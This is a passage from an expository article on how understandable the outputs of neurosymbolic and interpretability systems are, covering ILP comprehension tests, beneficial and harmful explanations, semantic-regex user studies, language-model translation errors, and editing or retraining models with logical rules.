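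Pix2Code and αILP meet the strong criterion, since they produce programs and rules. The ultra-strong criterion is harder to meet because the description must help people more than studying the examples alone would. Most people could probably recognise "all objects are cubes" from Pix2Code's 25 images alone, so they might learn nothing from even a perfectly readable program for that concept.

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their test on the reading tests that children take at school. The reader studies a logic program and then answers questions about it. With other people in it, their example looks like this:

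    p(X, Y)  :- p1(X, Z), p1(Z, Y).
    p1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
    p1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
    mother(ruth, david).
    father(david, anna).

    Is p(ruth, anna) true?

Ruth is David's mother and David is Anna's father, so p1 is true of both pairs and p is true of Ruth and Anna. A program's comprehensibility is the average accuracy of a group of people after they study it briefly, so it depends on the group as well as the program.

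In one experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned the definition of a relational concept from examples. The participants failed to learn the concept from examples themselves, but they applied Metagol's definition correctly. The researchers conclude that some relational concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once somebody states them.

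This is good evidence that a learned program can meet Michie's criterion, but weaker evidence about descriptions of neural networks. A reader of Metagol's definition can assume that a predicate such as `father` means what its name says, while a reader of NeSyFOLD's rules also has to consider what each kernel responds to.

### Named sub-concepts

The other experiment tested the effect of predicate invention, in which a system introduces a new predicate for part of a definition. In the program above, p1 is such a predicate. Without it, the definition of p needs a separate rule for each combination of parents:

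    p(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), father(Z, Y).
    p(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), mother(Z, Y).
    p(X, Y) :- mother(X, Z), father(Z, Y).
    p(X, Y) :- mother(X, Z), mother(Z, Y).

The version with p1 is shorter, with three rules and four conditions, while this one has four rules and eight conditions. But the reader has to work out that p1 means "parent". Muggleton and colleagues call a symbol public if everyone in the group already knows it and private if not. They found that comprehensibility depended on both the program's complexity and whether it contained anonymous symbols like p1.

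Renaming p1 to `parent` would probably make the program much easier to read without changing the number of rules or conditions. Renaming should also help with the anonymous parts of other systems' output, such as the exception `ab1` in a NeSyFOLD program or the function f8 in Pix2Code's library, which means that all objects are purple. Wüst and colleagues suggest adding descriptions in words to Pix2Code's library as future work.

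Giving kernels names can make a rule set easier to follow but also more misleading. Readers will assume that `bathtub(X)` refers to bathtubs, whereas they would know that the meaning of `52(X)` is missing. The family program doesn't have this problem, because the rules below p1 fully define p1.

### Explanations that make people worse

An explanation that is hard to understand may make people do worse than if they had no explanation. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation beneficial if people who receive it do better on new cases than people who learn from examples alone, and harmful if they do worse. For instance, if people who learned from examples alone chose the right move 70 percent of the time, an explanation would be harmful if people who received it did so only 60 percent of the time.

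Their main task was the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The disguise matters because most people already know how to play the original. Players take turns occupying cells on islands, and each cell holds a resource. A player wins by occupying three cells on one island or three cells with the same resource. Participants saw a position and chose between two highlighted moves.

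The explanations came from MIPlain, a program that learned winning strategies as rules and had a predicate for counting pairs. A pair is a line with two of a player's marks and an empty third square. In the notation of noughts and crosses, one of the rules reads:

    win_2(A, B) :- move(A, B), win_2_1(B).
    win_2_1(B)  :- number_of_pairs(B, x, 2), number_of_pairs(B, o, 0).

A move from board A to board B satisfies this rule if it leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none. Suppose X holds the top-left and bottom-right corners, O holds the centre and the top-right corner, and it is X's turn. If X takes the bottom-left corner, X gets a pair in the left column and another in the bottom row, and blocks O's diagonal. O can stop only one of the two threats, so X wins.

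An earlier program, MIGO, learned a strategy without the predicate for pairs. Its rule requires that O has no winning reply and that X can win whatever O does. In the example, four squares are empty after X's move, so a person who follows MIGO's rule has to imagine four replies by O and up to three answers to each, which makes as many as 12 final positions. With MIPlain's rule, the person only has to check the eight lines of one board. Ai and colleagues call the predicate for pairs an "executional shortcut".

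Even MIPlain's rule for a longer win requires the reader to look ahead. X makes a move that leaves exactly one pair, O blocks that pair, and X must then have a move that satisfies the rule above.

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which limits both how complex the explanation is to state and how much a person has to keep track of while carrying it out. In their trials, people given an explanation within the window did significantly better than people who learned unaided, and people given one outside it did significantly worse. Perhaps the explanation led them to drop a rough but workable approach and try a procedure they couldn't finish.

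Games may be an unusually hard case because the player has to consider future positions. A rule about a single image doesn't require that, so harm may be rarer there. But people's limited ability to carry out a rule should still matter. A reader can apply Pix2Code's `forall` by checking one object at a time, while following a chain of ERIC's rules over several layers means repeatedly deriving one set of bits from another.

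The order in which people see explanations also matters. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) found a pair of tasks that people understood better in one order than in the other. It also found tasks where explaining the first helped people understand the second. Teaching concepts in order of increasing complexity helped, and it led people to rediscover divide-and-conquer strategies. This suggests showing readers the functions in Pix2Code's library from simplest to most complex, since later functions build on earlier ones. But the study only established that such tasks exist, not how often the order matters.

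### A test of semantic regexes with 24 experts

The most direct evidence on descriptions of language-model features comes from Boggust and colleagues, who tested their semantic regexes (the structured text patterns) with 24 AI experts who work with language models in their own organisation. The test used 12 features of GPT-2 Small.

Each participant saw six descriptions, three in prose and three as semantic regexes, each for a different feature. For every description, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. For example, if the phrases activated the feature at 3, 9 and 12 and the near miss activated it at 2, the score would be 12 − 2 = 10. A high score requires knowing both what activates the feature and what does not.

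On 9 of the 12 features, the average score with semantic regexes was at least as high as with prose. The prose often contained details that misled people. One feature responds to variants of "expected to", and its semantic regex was `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`. The prose added that the phrase indicates anticipation of future events. One participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but this sentence strongly activated the feature. For the feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the semantic regex included "p.m." in their phrases. One reader of the prose took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.

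Prose descriptions did much better than semantic regexes on two features, for which the regexes were accurate but too short. One feature responds to days of the week within full sentences. Many people who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. People who saw the prose description, "days of the week indicating specific events", wrote longer phrases that activated it more. The regex lacked information about the form of the text around the word, so a more precise name for the category would not have helped.

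The participants needed little training. They received a short definition of the language and one example, and they asked more questions about the prose than about the semantic regexes. But they work with language models and are used to formal notation, so these results may not hold for other people.

The statistical evidence is weak. Twenty-four people responded to six descriptions each, which gives 144 responses, or an average of six per feature in each format. If the two formats were equally good and never tied, semantic regexes would win on at least 9 of 12 features about 7 percent of the time by chance, and the 9 in this study include ties. Boggust and colleagues describe the study's aim as qualitative and suggest larger crowdsourced studies to measure the benefit.

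They also selected features for which both descriptions were accurate, first by an automatic score and then by hand. This made sense for comparing formats, but it excluded features whose semantic regex was wrong. On average, unselected semantic regexes scored lower than the longer prose on most automatic measures, so a reader working through all of a model's features might do better with the prose.

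The study also doesn't test Michie's criterion. Participants saw only descriptions, whereas websites such as Neuronpedia also show the passages that activate a feature. To find out whether people learn anything from a semantic regex that they couldn't learn from those passages, the study would have needed a group that saw only the passages.

Other studies of the systems described so far asked people for judgements. In La Rosa and Gilpin's study of neuron formulas, 100 people rated how relevant the formulas were and whether their concepts appeared in the images. The tests of Concept Induction's labels measured how neurons responded to images from a web search, so they don't show whether a reader could use the labels. A label like "central reservation" might seem clear and still lead people to the wrong prediction, since most images without a central reservation also activated its neuron.

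### Rule count as a substitute

Researchers usually count rules and conditions instead of testing descriptions on people, and this measure has a basis in psychology. Chess experts had struggled to understand the large decision trees that other systems learned, so one early system for chess endgames limited every definition to seven clauses, give or take two, the supposed capacity of short-term memory. NeuroLogic's rules for tweets average 28 clauses for each emotion, which is far too long by that standard.

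However, the count is little help in comparing how easy programs of similar length are to understand. It is the same whether a predicate is named `p1` or `parent`. MIGO's rule for the two-step win is about as short as MIPlain's, but it takes far more work to follow.

The arrangement of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues summarise a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues that compared decision lists with decision sets. In a list, a rule applies only if no rule above it applies, while each rule in a set can be read separately. People who saw the sets answered questions about the classifier faster and more accurately than people who saw the lists. Their written descriptions of a class were also shorter and three times as accurate.

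A NeSyFOLD program works like a decision list, so the kitchen rule in the earlier example applies only after the bathroom and bedroom rules have failed. Each rule could stand alone if the later rules included the negated conditions of the earlier ones. This would make the program longer, but it might still be easier to use.

How easy people find a format can also differ from how well they use it. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked people to rank classifiers by how understandable they seemed. Participants ranked decision trees above rules, and they ranked more complex models lower in only one of the two cases studied. That same year, Huysmans and colleagues gave people problems to solve and found that decision tables led to the most accurate, fastest and most confident answers. Their participants also preferred the tables. Allahyari and Lavesson collected rankings, so their study could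 not show whether people were better at using the format they preferred.

An explanation can also increase trust, which is a mixed benefit. In a 2009 study by Lim and colleagues, people who learned why a system had acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. s(CASP) prints this kind of explanation for NeSyFOLD's answers. If the network has detected a bed that isn't there, the explanation will read just as well, and a trusting reader may not check the photograph.

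### Translating programs into prose

Few people can read lambda calculus, so Wüst and colleagues had language models translate Pix2Code's programs into English. The model received a program in its raw form, the table of codes for attributes and values, and two solved examples. GPT-4 translated all seven test programs correctly. Gemini, given the same seven, got four wrong:

| What the program tests | Gemini's translation |
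|---|---|
| Every object is brown, or every object is a cube | "All objects are either cubes and made of rubber or are brown." |
| Every object is small, and at least one is purple | "All objects are small and there exists a green object." |
| Three objects are gray | "All objects have size large." |
| More than two objects are blue | "There are more than 2 objects with size large." |

Some of these errors probably come from the codes. The number 1 stands for both "blue" and "large", and 0 for both "cube" and "rubber", so the model has to keep track of which attribute each number belongs to. Replacing the numbers with words before the translation would remove this difficulty. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

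Each sentence in the table is still fluent and describes a plausible concept, so someone who reads only the translation has no reason to doubt it. Someone who read the third sentence would think that Pix2Code had failed to learn the concept, although the program was right on every test scene. The translation is another post-hoc description, so its fidelity must be checked too.

This kind of check is easier with a program than with a neural network. For the last row, we could run the program on a scene with three small blue objects and nothing else. The program returns true, but the translation implies that it should return false. We could also have another model turn the English sentence back into a program and compare the two programs' answers on thousands of generated scenes.

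### Editing the vocabulary

A person who understands a wrong program may be able to correct it. Wüst and colleagues distinguish removing functions from the library, adding functions, and rewriting existing ones, and they tested the first two.

In the test of removal, the example images contained only cyan objects, although the intended concept was about metal objects and a cube. Deleting the functions for colour raised accuracy to 100 percent, but the edit took more work than deleting a single word, because Pix2Code usually uses the number 7 both for cyan and for the position of the material entry in an object's list. Deleting 7 would therefore also have removed the direct way to test for metal.

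The researchers therefore first renumbered the values so that they could delete one without losing another. (Their published table gives cyan and cube the same new number, presumably by mistake, since deleting it would have removed cubes too.) They then deleted the code for cyan, the position of the colour entry, every library function that used either, and the stored solutions to training tasks that contained them. They retrained the code model on what was left and searched again. A user without programming experience could state the correction, "ignore colour", but would need a tool to carry it out.

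For counting, they added one function for each of the four attributes. The one for colour is:

    (λ (x) (λ (y) (count (map (λ (z) (index 5 z)) y) x)))

The new function takes a colour x and a list of objects y, looks up the colour of every object and counts how many match. "There are three gray objects" now requires four primitives (`eq?`, the new function, `gray` and `3`) instead of seven. After one more round of training, accuracy on the counting concepts rose from 55.5 percent to nearly 90 percent. All 47 of these concepts involve a number, so the new functions suited the test well. The gain would be smaller on a mixture of concepts, and each extra function adds another option to the search.

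Vision-Language Programs use a vocabulary of ordinary words, so they are simpler to edit. Wüst and colleagues noticed that programs based on InternVL3 rarely mentioned size, although the rules in CLEVR-Hans3 depend on it, because the model often left "small" and "large" out of its object lists. This may be because whether a cube is small depends on what is next to it. The researchers added functions that ask the model directly for an object's size relative to the others, and accuracy rose to 96 percent.

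The paper isn't clear about which model this was. It introduces the problem with the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 but credits the 96 percent to the 14-billion-parameter one, and the figure caption gives only "InternVL3". The gain is about 22 points either way, because the two models scored 74 and 73 percent in the main test.

For Qwen3-VL, the researchers removed the words "red" and "gold" from the vocabulary. The correct rule for one task was "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere", but the search had found a rule that amounts to "either there is a red object or there is no gold metal cylinder, but not both", which fits 19 of the 20 example images. A person who reads this rule would suspect a coincidence, even without knowing the right one. Removing the two words improved accuracy by 13.3 percent, or about eight of the 60 test images if the figure means percentage points.

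### Who made the edits

The researchers made all of these edits themselves, so the results show that a suitable edit works once somebody has chosen it. A user would have to notice that a program is wrong, find the cause, choose an edit and check that it hasn't broken anything else. None of the four experiments measured how often people manage this.

In the cyan experiment, the researchers had introduced the misleading colour themselves, and they added functions for size because they knew that the correct rules involved size. A user who already knows the full rule doesn't need to search for it, so a realistic user would know only part of it, such as a biologist who knows that background colour is irrelevant to the species. The red and gold experiment comes closest to that case, because the researchers found the problem by reading the programs and looking at the images.

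A fair test would give users both right and wrong programs without saying which is which. Otherwise the test could not detect harmful edits. A user who distrusts colour might remove it from a task where it matters, and Pix2Code could then no longer find the correct program.

Edits to rules can have side effects too. William Clancey asked in 1983 whether a uniform set of if-then rules can hold expert knowledge once people other than the original author modify the rules or use them for teaching. The invented bathroom program from earlier shows the difficulty. Its first two rules are:

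    target(X, 'bathroom') :- bathtub(X), not bed(X).
    target(X, 'bedroom')  :- bed(X), not ab1(X).

Suppose an editor wants the program to label any photograph with a visible tub as a bathroom, even if the network wrongly detects a bed, so they delete `not bed(X)` from the bathroom rule. The program now also labels every hotel room with a visible tub as a bathroom. The bedroom rule is unchanged, but the program never reaches it for those rooms. Someone who reviewed only the edited line could easily miss this effect.

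An edit to the rules takes effect immediately if the rules have replaced the network's final layers, but if they only describe the network, it changes only the description. Either way, the edit does not correct a kernel that responds to the wrong thing.

### Retraining the network with a rule

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes letting users correct the network itself. A user collects images that show a concept and images that don't. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of one layer, learns to separate the two groups. Its output becomes a predicate with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The user can then write a rule with such predicates and check how fully the network satisfies it. If the user doesn't like the result, they add a different rule as a training goal.

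The paper's example is an image classifier's idea of a zebra. Each probe learned from 150 images of its concept and as many without it. The rule "a horse-like animal with stripes is a zebra" had a truth degree of 0.98 over 3,000 images. The classifier therefore also called the quagga a zebra. The quagga is an extinct relative whose striped coat was brown. To change this, the paper adds the rule

    for all x: equid(x) and stripe(x) and not bw(x) → not zebra(x)

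where `equid` means horse-like and `bw` means black and white. The network satisfied this rule to a degree of 0.09 before retraining and 0.94 after five rounds of it.

The higher number alone wouldn't prove that the correction worked as intended, because the network could also have satisfied the rule by no longer detecting stripes on the quagga. It still detected them after retraining, when "horse-like and striped" had a degree of 0.97 for the quagga image and "zebra" had fallen to 0.08. But both figures come from a single image, and neither measures whether the network still recognises other animals as well as before.

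The correction also relies on the probes. If most of the example images for `bw` were black-and-white photographs, the probe might respond to the lack of colour in the whole picture, and retraining would teach the network to use the wrong property. The truth degree wouldn't reveal this, because it comes from the same probe.

Researchers, not users, also produced the zebra example. The paper acknowledges that people may find logic a barrier, and suggests tools to help them write queries. It also describes earlier experiments on predicting income, credit risk and repeat offending, which added rules requiring equal treatment of men and women with similar risk. The rules improved measures of fairness without reducing accuracy. But even a user who can read such formulas may misunderstand what the system does with them. The rules use "for all", which in ordinary logic allows no exceptions, whereas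 the system combines the truth degrees of many cases, for instance by averaging them. With averaging, a network that treats nine pairs of applicants equally and the tenth unequally satisfies the rule to a degree of 0.9.
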